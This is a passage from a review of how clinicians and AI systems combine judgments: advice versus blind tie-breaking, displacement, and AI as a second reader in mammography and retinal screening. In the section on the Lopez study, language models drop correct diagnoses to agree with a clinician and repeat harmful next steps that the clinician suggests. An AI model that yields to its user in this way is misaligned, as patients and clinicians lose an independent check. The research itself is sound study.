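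*Herding* happens when later judges follow earlier ones. A second doctor who sees that the first doctor and the AI both found a fracture can easily agree, and the three matching opinions may then contain only one independent judgment. Blind parallel judgment prevents this among the first readers, but herding can still happen at arbitration if the tie-breaker sees the earlier answers.

AI-first and simultaneous display are hard to separate in practice, because a doctor with the case and the AI's output on the same screen can look at either one first. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), group them as arrangements in which clinicians don't have to form their own view before seeing the AI's.

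### AI advice compared with the confirmation tree

The largest comparison of advice with blind judgment, by Berger and colleagues, compared AI as advisor with the hybrid confirmation tree. It covered more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also had higher sensitivity in every dataset and higher specificity in half of them.

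The two arrangements settle disagreements between the first person and the AI in different ways. The table compares the tie-breakers' results, given earlier, with those of people who received advice.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

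In 1,000 cases, the advised people would settle about 175 of the 340 disagreements correctly and the tie-breakers about 210. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, while the advised people mostly kept their first answer. Keeping it helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in most disagreements.

A tie-breaker therefore only has to solve the case, whereas a person given advice must recognise whether the AI is right. In the earlier example, where doctors were 80% accurate, the AI was 85% accurate and their errors were independent, the tree was right 91.2% of the time. A doctor who responded to advice at the pooled rates in the table would be right 83.4% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. To match the tree, that doctor would have to accept 80% of the correct advice and reject 80% of the wrong advice. The real gap was much smaller, because tie-breakers often made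 the same mistakes as the AI.

Less accurate people gained most from the tree. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, the tree beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third. But when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice, whoever went first. A hospital that makes whoever is free the tie-breaker could lose the benefit.

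The tree used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the advised person worked alone. Some of the tree's gain may therefore come from the extra labour. Berger and colleagues did not test a fairer alternative, such as an advised person who can call a colleague.

Second, "AI as advisor" covers several orders here. In three datasets, people answered, saw the advice and revised at once. In three medical datasets, they judged the same images again in a later round with the AI's answer in view. In the other four, one group worked alone and a different group saw the AI's output along with the case, so the researchers had to use the difference between the groups to infer how often people took advice. In the later rounds, an endoscopist who watches the same video two weeks later may change the diagnosis without any help from the AI, and the calculation counts this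 as taking advice. The ten datasets support the tree over advice in general, but they can't show which order of advice is best.

### Good judgment about advice and willingness to take it

People can fail with advice because they cannot tell good from bad, or because they take too little of it or too much. Berger and colleagues separated these problems with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here, the signal is correct advice. The *hit rate* is how often people accept correct advice that contradicts their first answer, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often they accept wrong advice that does so. Two quantities follow:

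d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero if people accept right and wrong advice equally often. Bias, c, is positive if they tend to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

The pooled hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Advised people had little ability to tell good advice from bad, and a strong tendency to reject both. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, which by the same formulas gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. On these averages, tie-breakers were hardly better than advised people at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differed mainly in siding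 with the AI more often.

This suggests that advised people could match the tree just by deferring more to the AI. With a d′ of 0.43 and the best possible bias, they would be right in about 63% of disagreements, compared with 62% for the tie-breakers. But they would accept wrong advice 82% of the time, so they would provide little real oversight of the AI. These figures are rough because the averages cover very different tasks.

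Whether bias or discrimination mattered more depended on the dataset. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have matched the tree just by taking more advice. In judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have closed the gap. The signal detection model correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some with explanations and some of people at different skill levels.

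### When the AI's errors are rare but grave

The tree was about 10 points more accurate than AI as advisor when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. This average counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital may want to give some mistakes more weight than others.

At the pooled rates, replacing the advised person with the tree would correct about 78 mistakes per 1,000 cases in which the person had rejected correct AI advice. It would also add about 43 mistakes in which the AI was wrong and the tie-breaker agreed with it. If each added mistake did more than 1.8 times as much harm as each corrected one, the tree would do more harm overall despite being more accurate.

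This break-even point rises as the AI makes fewer errors. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements and people behaved as before, the tree would correct about ten mistakes for each one it added. That would be worthwhile if both kinds of mistake led to an unnecessary blood test, but not if the added mistake meant sending home a patient with meningitis.

Relying on advice can still be risky. People rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but in experiments where the AI was wrong quite often. Berger and colleagues warn that people may default to the AI's suggestion when they have little time and know it is usually better than they are. A very reliable AI on a busy ward meets both conditions, so staff there may be least likely to reject its rare wrong advice.

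Another option is to keep the judgments blind but treat a yes differently from a no. For a dangerous condition, a doctor's suspicion could be enough to order a test, so the AI could never overrule it. A tie-breaker would be needed only when the doctor sees nothing and the AI flags the condition. This would produce more false alarms, as any move towards a polyarchy does.

### Why explanations gave mixed results

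Developers often hope that an explanation will help people judge the AI's advice. Four of the ten datasets included a total of sixteen conditions with explanations, which added 50,390 judgments. Some explanations highlighted the words behind a prediction, some showed similar examples, and those in one study marked the features of a skin lesion that had led to the diagnosis. The tree was more accurate in eleven of the sixteen comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three.

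All three losses came from the hotel reviews. People were barely better than chance at that task, so they broke ties almost at random. If errors were independent, the tree would have been right about 70% of the time, while anyone who always followed the AI would have been right 87% of the time. An explanation could beat the tree on this task just by persuading people to follow the AI, whether or not they understood its reasons.

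Berger and colleagues found no consistent sign that explanations improved discrimination or made people more willing to take advice. Among the dermatologists, explanations did no better than plain advice, while the tree added 3 points. The mixed results therefore reflect people's ability to do the task more than the quality of the explanations, so a tie-breaker is useful only if they can solve the case.

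### Kasparov's law and displaced AI

The idea that the arrangement may matter more than its members has a history in chess. After watching tournaments in which people could use computers, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat either a strong machine alone or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, tested both claims on radiological double reading. Twelve radiologists judged 427 knee MRI scans, and the researchers excluded the most and least accurate radiologists. They then simulated groups in which a radiologist read first, an AI with 81.7% accuracy read second, and another radiologist could read third. All readings were blind, partly to prevent over-reliance on the AI, so even the third reader did not know that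 the first two had disagreed.

Under majority vote, these groups were right 87.7% of the time. A stronger AI working alone was right 84.5% of the time, better than any of the ten radiologists. That supports Kasparov's first claim for accuracy, but the stronger AI missed fewer injuries than the groups (95% sensitivity against 83%) and raised more false alarms (76% specificity against 91%). If a missed injury were much worse than a false alarm, the stronger AI might still be the better choice.

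For the second claim, the researchers compared groups drawn from the five less accurate radiologists, who averaged 79%, with groups drawn from the five more accurate ones, who averaged 82%. The weaker groups were right 87.0% of the time with majority vote, while the stronger groups were right 83.8% of the time when the more confident of the first two readers decided. When both used majority vote, the stronger groups were about one point more accurate. Within this narrow range of skill, the choice of rule affected accuracy more than the choice of radiologists.

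Cabitza and colleagues (2025) compared blind judgment with two kinds of advice in four medical studies. They call the blind arrangement *displacement* because it removes the AI from the clinician's view. It uses the same rule as the confirmation tree. The table gives accuracy under each arrangement.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | AI first or simultaneous | Person first, with revision | Displacement |
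|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | Not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos | 77% | 82% | Not tested | 80% | 85% |

Displacement did best in three studies, although its lead on spinal X-rays was too small to be a clear difference. On heart tracings, it did worse than the AI alone. The participants in that study were right only 54% of the time without help, so a second participant could add little, as with the hotel reviews.

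Clinicians are often asked to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, as a safeguard against over-reliance. In both studies that compared this with showing the AI's answer from the start, committing first did worse. The knee study used different scans for each order and the heart study used different people, so neither isolates the effect of order. Both studies used a simulated AI, and the heart study had only 20 tracings. But the result fits the advice data, where people who had already answered were slow to change their minds.

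The displacement figures come from simulations that recombined first judgments, so here too nobody acted as a tie-breaker. Displacement would have needed a second person on 32% of the knee scans. Cabitza and colleagues also offer a formula for predicting an arrangement's accuracy before a hospital chooses one. It identified the best option in all four studies, but it predicted 89% for displacement on the endoscopy videos, compared with 85% in the simulation. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

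### Whether simultaneous review contradicts these findings

A meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI seems to point the other way. Liu and colleagues found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, did better than a sequential hand-off (summarised in Qian, 2026, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*). Clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Qian's summary gives no effect sizes.

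The findings mostly concern different comparisons. As Qian describes it, the meta-analysis compared two ways for a clinician and an AI to work together. Berger and colleagues compared advice with the tree, which adds a second person and keeps everyone blind to the others' judgments. Simultaneous review could therefore be the best form of advice and still perform worse than the tree.

The head-to-head results from Cabitza and colleagues are consistent with the meta-analysis, since showing clinicians the AI's answer early worked better than having them answer first and then revise, on both knee scans and heart tracings. The agreement is tentative because "sequential hand-off" could also mean that the AI finishes its work and passes it to a clinician, rather than that the clinician answers first.

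The choice then depends largely on staffing and skill. If only one clinician is available, the evidence slightly favours showing the AI's answer together with the case. If a second skilled clinician is available, blind judgment with a tie-breaker has usually been more accurate. When clinicians are much less accurate than the AI, as in the heart study, a second one may not help. Real-time tests that give each arrangement the same amount of clinician time would compare them better than recombined data can.

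### When clinicians influence the AI

Asking the clinician to answer first protects the clinician's judgment from the AI. But if the AI is a language model and the clinician's opinion goes into the prompt, that opinion may influence the AI's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models.

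Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then saw the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which model and clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 66% to 94%, and the share for next steps rose from 20% to 54%. A clinician who saw the second answer might mistake it for independent confirmation, although much of the agreement appeared only after the model had read the clinician's list.

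An expert clinician's reasoning made models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, but the expert's list contained that diagnosis, so some of the gain was copying. Misleading reasoning, which left out the correct diagnosis, made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model. Results for some newer models barely changed.

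The misleading input also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might choose, and expert clinicians rated how much harm each could do. On average, models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of 20 runs. When the researchers kept only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure for potentially fatal steps fell to 5%. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

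Models, like people, vary in how readily they accept advice. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the correct one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning usually kept its answer, giving up a wrong diagnosis in about 27% of cases and a correct one in about 6%. Neither model is a dependable check on a clinician, because GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right, and GPT-5 may disagree only because it rarely changes its answer. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are already dated.

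Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician's message began with an admission of uncertainty, GPT-5 regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input. But the admission did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most harmful steps. For models that conform easily, they recommend getting the AI's answer before entering any clinical opinion.

That advice protects the AI's judgment but risks anchoring the clinician. Software could protect both by sending the model only the case and hiding its answer until the clinician has committed to a diagnosis. A case summary written by a clinician would still influence the model, because it reflects what that clinician thought important, but later agreement would be stronger evidence.

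### Shared AI help and the errors of a group

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's mistakes become more alike when they use the same AI. In the first of two experiments, at a large teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees with no experience of diagnosing scans learned to judge lung CT scans as benign or malignant. All attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop, then judged 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to have AI help during the workshop, while judging the 30 scans, both times or neither time. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

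The researchers then formed every possible group of three trainees within each condition and took the majority answer. They compared its accuracy with what it would have been if the group members' errors were independent.

| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
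| Judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The gap between the last two columns is the accuracy lost to shared errors. AI help during judging cut it from 5.1 points to 2.3. AI help only in the workshop raised it to 6.4, even though individual trainees became more accurate.

A second measure gives a similar result after adjusting for accuracy. For each mistake a trainee made, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the same condition also made it. The average fell from 47 with no help to 41 with workshop help and 26 with help during judging. But this count falls whenever people make fewer mistakes. If the mistakes had been spread randomly across the scans, the averages would have been about 27, 24 and 20. The overlap was therefore about 1.8 times the random level with no help, 1.7 times with workshop help and 1.3 times with help during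 judging. The workshop reduced the number of mistakes but hardly changed how much they clustered.

The trainees' responses to the AI may explain why a shared tool made their errors less alike. Those with help only during judging were wrong on 23% of the judgments where the AI was right, and on 33% of those where it was wrong. Their mistakes were spread fairly evenly because they often resisted the AI when it was wrong and sometimes when it was right. Without help, trainees tended to fail on the same scans. If they had copied the AI every time, every group would have repeated its five errors, and no majority vote could have been more than 83.3% accurate.

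The second experiment found a similar effect after the AI was removed. In it, 80 trainees had AI help for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. They got 87.7% of those last scans right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had help, and their groups lost half as much accuracy to shared errors. He and colleagues suggest that trainees who compare their own view with the AI's on each case develop more varied ways of judging. A workshop in which everyone studies the same annotated examples seems to teach a more uniform approach.

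The result may not extend to experienced radiologists or to people who follow the AI more closely. The trainees could win money for accuracy, which encouraged them to think for themselves, and they knew the AI could be wrong. The groups were simulated, and their members never discussed a scan. Receiving help only while judging scans also lowered the trainees' individual sensitivity by 8 points, to 71%, so they missed more cancers even though their overall accuracy rose. Groups of three trainees with this kind of help were right 82.6% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

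## Breast screening with AI as one of two readers

Breast screening offers better evidence than most of the comparisons so far, in which nobody settled disagreements. Researchers have tested AI both in live screening and with real arbitrators judging its output.

### Double reading in the UK

The NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, usually radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Centres differ in which cases they send to arbitration. Some send only disagreements, so a woman is recalled if both readers choose recall. Others arbitrate every case that either reader would recall, even when both agree.

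The second reader can sometimes see the first reader's opinion. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes seven sites in the UK and Hungary where the first reader judged alone but the second could look up the first's opinion. An AI system that receives only the images can't be influenced by that opinion.

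AI can enter this process in three roles.

| Role | What the AI does | How it affects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement reader | Gives its own answer, recall or no recall, in place of the second reader | Its answer counts as a vote, and disagreement with the human reader leads to arbitration |
| Decision support | Marks suspicious areas for the human readers | It has no vote but may change a reader's mind |
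| Triage | Scores each mammogram before anyone reads it | The score determines how many people read the case |

Replacing the second reader with an AI system is attractive mainly because it saves staff time. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) report that the UK has a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists, which is forecast to reach 40% by 2028. They tested whether an AI system could take the second reader's place.

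### The NHS arbitration study

The researchers used mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, 25,000 from each. They started with women screened in 2016 and replaced some with women screened between 2011 and 2018 whose follow-up was more complete. The AI system, made by Google, could not process the images of 4,354 women, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images. Another 44 women had incomplete or conflicting records, which left 45,602.

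The study counted each woman in both arms. The human arm used the recorded decisions of her original two readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Both arms then followed each centre's own arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every recall. The two arms produced a total of 8,732 cases for arbitration.

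Twenty-two NHS readers then arbitrated these cases in pairs, and each pair had to agree on whether to recall the woman. They looked at her current mammogram and any from the previous round before they saw the earlier opinions. In the human arm, they saw two readers' notes and sketches, while in the AI arm they saw one reader's notes and a copy of the images with AI-drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The boxes had no scores. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before.

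A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram. This covers cancers found at the original screening, cancers found between screening rounds (*interval cancers*), and cancers found at the next round three years later. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the result if every woman flagged by at least one reader had been recalled, and the second is the result after arbitration.

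| Group | Women | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next round | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 723 | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| No cancer (specificity) | 44,879 | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

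The final sensitivities look low because the original screening had missed more than half of the cancers. Of the 723 cancers, the AI arm found 356 and the human arm found 347, a difference in sensitivity of 1.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2). The difference in specificity was 0.3 points (0.0 to 0.6).

The study mainly tested whether the AI arm was *non-inferior*, meaning no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure. It was non-inferior on both. The margin was generous for specificity, because both arms recalled only about 4% of women and a 5-point drop in specificity would have more than doubled that rate. But the measured differences were so small that the AI arm would probably have met a much stricter margin too.

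The human arm also shows how much arbitration varies between panels. The original process had recalled all 352 women whose cancers it found. When new arbitrators judged the same readers' opinions, they decided not to recall 26 of those women. Some of this difference may come from the study conditions, since the new arbitrators worked from transcribed notes and their decisions did not affect any patient.

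### Fewer readings but more arbitration

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of screen readings done by people. It also created more disagreements to settle, and the size of the increase depended heavily on the centre's rule.

| | Centre 1 (disagreements only) | Centre 2 (every recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings, human arm | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Screen readings, AI arm | 23,019 | 22,583 |
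| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% |

Part of the contrast arises because centre 2 already arbitrated 11.3% of cases and centre 1 only 3.9%. But centre 1 also had the larger absolute increase, with 1,267 extra arbitrations compared with 567 at centre 2. The AI performed about equally well at both centres, but at least one of the two human readers flagged 11% of the women without cancer at centre 2, compared with 6% at centre 1. Readers may recall more freely when they know that someone will check every recall. Replacing a reader who recalls freely removes many arbitrations, while the AI adds its own.

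The remaining work also shifts towards arbitration. The study assumes that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading. On that assumption, arbitration rises from 9% to 32% of all reader time at centre 1 and from 22% to 41% at centre 2. Warren and colleagues note that, depending on the centre, different professional groups may do the reading and the arbitration. A department could therefore have spare readers and a growing queue for arbitration at the same time.

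### How much reading time the AI saved

Warren and colleagues report that the AI arm needed 40% less reading time overall, with savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Their own table implies less. If one screen reading counts as one unit and one arbitration as five:

human arm: 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449 units

AI arm: 45,602 + 5 × 5,283 = 72,017 units

The saving is 36,432 units, or 34% of the human arm's total workload. The published figure of 40% comes from dividing the same saving by 91,204, the number of screen readings in the human arm. That calculation subtracts the AI arm's extra arbitrations from the saving but leaves the human arm's arbitrations out of the total workload.

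The correction has the largest effect at centre 2, where arbitration was already a large part of the work. It lowers the saving there from 44% to 34%, and at centre 1 from 36% to 33%, so the apparent advantage of arbitrating every recall almost disappears.

The women whose images the AI could not process would still need two human readers. The paper mentions them when discussing the savings but does not include them in its published percentages. Adding their 8,708 readings to both arms lowers the overall saving to about 31%.

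The five-to-one ratio of arbitration time to reading time is also uncertain. It comes from a study published in 2005, and Warren and colleagues call it a simplified assumption. If an arbitration took ten times as long as a reading, the saving would be about 22%, before counting the women whose images the AI could not process. The finding that the AI arm saves time is still safe, because it would hold unless an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading.

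### Why the arbitrators rejected early detections

Arbitration removed most of the AI arm's apparent advantage in finding cancers years earlier. Before arbitration, its two readers had flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21, so the AI arm's lead fell from 73 cancers to 10.

The arbitrators were selective in rejecting the AI's findings. The next table covers only the women the AI flagged. The first two totals are approximate because they come from published percentages.

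| Women flagged by the AI | Number | Overruled at arbitration | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | About 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbitrators kept nearly all the cancers that the original readers had also found. But they dismissed the AI's flags on cancers diagnosed later about as often as its false alarms, which suggests they could barely tell the two apart.

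Poor localisation explains part of this. The arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged, and experts had marked the cancer's position for 84 of them. In 36 of these 84, the AI had drawn its boxes in the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and found nothing had good reason to dismiss the flag, and a recall might not have led to the cancer. In 24 others, the AI had boxed only the cancer. In another 20, it had boxed the cancer along with other areas, and in the remaining four it had found one cancer and missed another. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer, so correct boxes often appeared alongside false ones.

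Earlier mammograms may also have led arbitrators to overrule the AI. About 75% of the 93 women had one from the previous round, compared with about 50% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The arbitrators knew that the AI does not compare new images with old ones. If a marked area looked the same as it had three years earlier, they could reasonably take it as harmless. However, among cases with earlier images, the arbitrators said these had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases, only slightly more than the 60% for all AI-arm cases.

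The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all cases in the AI arm. This is weak evidence about the cause, because people who have just rejected an answer are likely to rate it poorly. In surveys after the study, 12 of the 21 arbitrators who replied thought the AI unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits). Fifteen "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

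The study's results do not justify recalling everyone whom the AI flags. Of the AI flags that the arbitrators overruled, 2,307 were false alarms and 93 were cancers. Accepting every flag would therefore have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with about four or five under existing practice in the study. The ratio rises to about 48 to one if only the 48 cancers that the AI had located at least in part are counted.

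The 24 cancers that the AI boxed without any false marks are a more promising target. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box, letting the AI use earlier images, and reducing false boxes. Programmes could also send women with very high AI scores straight to further tests. The study tested none of these changes.

Two other limits matter when applying the results. The first is that Google employees were among the researchers. The second is that about 89% of the AI's training images came from machines made by Hologic, which also made nearly all the machines at the two centres. Siemens made 16% of the machines in the national programme, but under 1% of the training images came from Siemens machines. On Siemens images, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower than the human arm's, but this could be chance because there were only 35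 cancers.

### What the earlier simulation could not detect

Before this study, the best estimates came from simulations. In one, Sharma and colleagues combined the original first reader's decisions with those of an AI system called Mia in 275,900 screening cases. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the arbitrators' original decision, or the second reader's if the case had never gone to arbitration.

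This rule limits what the AI can contribute. When both original readers had cleared a woman and the AI flagged her, no arbitration had taken place, so the simulation used the second reader's answer and cleared her again. A cancer that both readers had missed therefore stayed missed even if the AI flagged it, and the AI's false alarms in such cases caused no extra recalls. In the UK data, simulated sensitivity was 83.9% with the AI and 86.1% without it, while specificity was 97.1% both ways.

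The simulation was more useful for planning staff time. It estimated that AI would increase the arbitration rate (3.3% to 12.3%) and reduce human workload by 30.0% to 44.8%. The corrected savings from the NHS study are near the lower end of that range.

The new arbitrators caught a few of the cancers that such a simulation would have missed, but they agreed with the old decisions more often than one might have hoped given the AI's early detections. Whether screening with AI finds cancer earlier depends on whether the arbitrators accept the AI's findings.

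### Matching the AI's threshold to its human partners

An AI detection that arbitrators reject uses their time without helping the patient, so the AI's threshold should suit the people who judge its flags. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from 6,904 retinal photographs taken at a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists and an AI system independently judged whether each photograph showed any of three eye diseases. The researchers then replaced each specialist in turn with the AI and used the other two as first reader and tie-breaker.

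The specialists differed most on age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Reader 1 flagged 17.4% of the photographs, reader 3 flagged 12.5% and reader 2 flagged 7.8%. The reference diagnosis was positive in 14.2%.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| AI replaces reader 2, who flagged least | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| AI replaces reader 3 | 91.6% | 97.9% |
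| AI replaces reader 1, who flagged most | 84.2% | 99.7% |

The AI helped most when it replaced the most conservative reader. When it replaced reader 1, each of its detections needed support from one of the two more conservative specialists and often did not get it. Baek and colleagues suggest that a highly sensitive AI may complement readers who flag few cases. Their results don't fully support this, since the group with the two most conservative readers gained nothing.

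The best threshold depended on the disease. For macular degeneration, raising the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5% increased the sensitivity of the group with readers 1 and 2 from 85.4% to 94.0% and lowered its specificity from 99.2% to 96.7%. For retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein in the retina, the same change raised group sensitivity by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

A lenient threshold can also create work, as it did for that second disease, vein occlusion. Pairs of specialists disagreed about it in only 0.2% to 0.3% of photographs, while a specialist and the AI disagreed in 7.3%. The AI had raised 492 false alarms, and the specialists overturned all or nearly all of them. Total human readings still fell by nearly half, because the AI had replaced one full reading of every photograph. But a clinic with plenty of readers and only one arbitrator might prefer a stricter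 threshold.

Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes the AI. As in the mammogram simulation, nobody arbitrated live. The three specialists' labels also contributed to the reference diagnosis, which gave the all-human group an advantage. The NHS study had live arbitrators, but it set one AI threshold per centre rather than adjusting it to suit each pair.

### Trials in working screening programmes

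Prospective studies follow women through screening as it happens, so AI can change who gets further tests. The four main programmes gave AI different roles, so not all of their results apply to AI that replaces a human reader.

| Programme | Role of the AI | Human readers | When readers see its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Independent reader | Two, with replacement of one also assessed | Not while reading |
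| MASAI, Sweden | Triage and decision support | One for most women, two for the highest scores | While reading |
| PRAIM, Germany | Decision support | Two | A "normal" tag before reading, a warning after a reader clears a suspicious image |
| EDITH, UK | Replacement in one arm, triage in another | One or two | Before reading in the triage arm |

ScreenTrustCAD is the trial most similar to the NHS study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any examination above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). The result supports non-inferiority in live screening, but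 the gain was small, as in the NHS study.

The gain was larger in the MASAI trial, which used a different configuration. One radiologist read examinations with an AI score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks as they read. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard double reading, and the screen-reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

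In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results for 105,915 randomised women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's test for non-inferiority, but the ratio of 0.88 had a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announces "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The university also reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

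Sensitivity in MASAI was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The NHS study's sensitivity of 49% is lower mostly because it counted cancers found at the next screening round as missed, whereas MASAI counted interval cancers but not next-round ones. Without the next-round cancers, sensitivity in the NHS study would be about 69% in the AI arm and 68% in the human arm, though its interval between screens was also longer.

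The PRAIM study kept two radiologists and let each choose, for every examination, whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged clearly normal examinations before the radiologists read them. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software showed a warning with the suspected location, and the radiologist could reconsider. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were nearly equal.

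PRAIM's warning reached the reader before the reading was final, whereas the NHS arbitrators saw the AI's marks only after another reader had decided. The warnings were also rarer, applying to 1.5% of the examinations in PRAIM's AI group, while the AI in the NHS study flagged nearly 8% of women. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those cancers might have been found without the warning, because the other radiologist could have flagged them.

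PRAIM was not randomised, and its results depend on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. After adjustment for which radiologists read the images and how the AI had classified them, the rate was 37.4 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other. A placebo analysis found little sign of remaining bias. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

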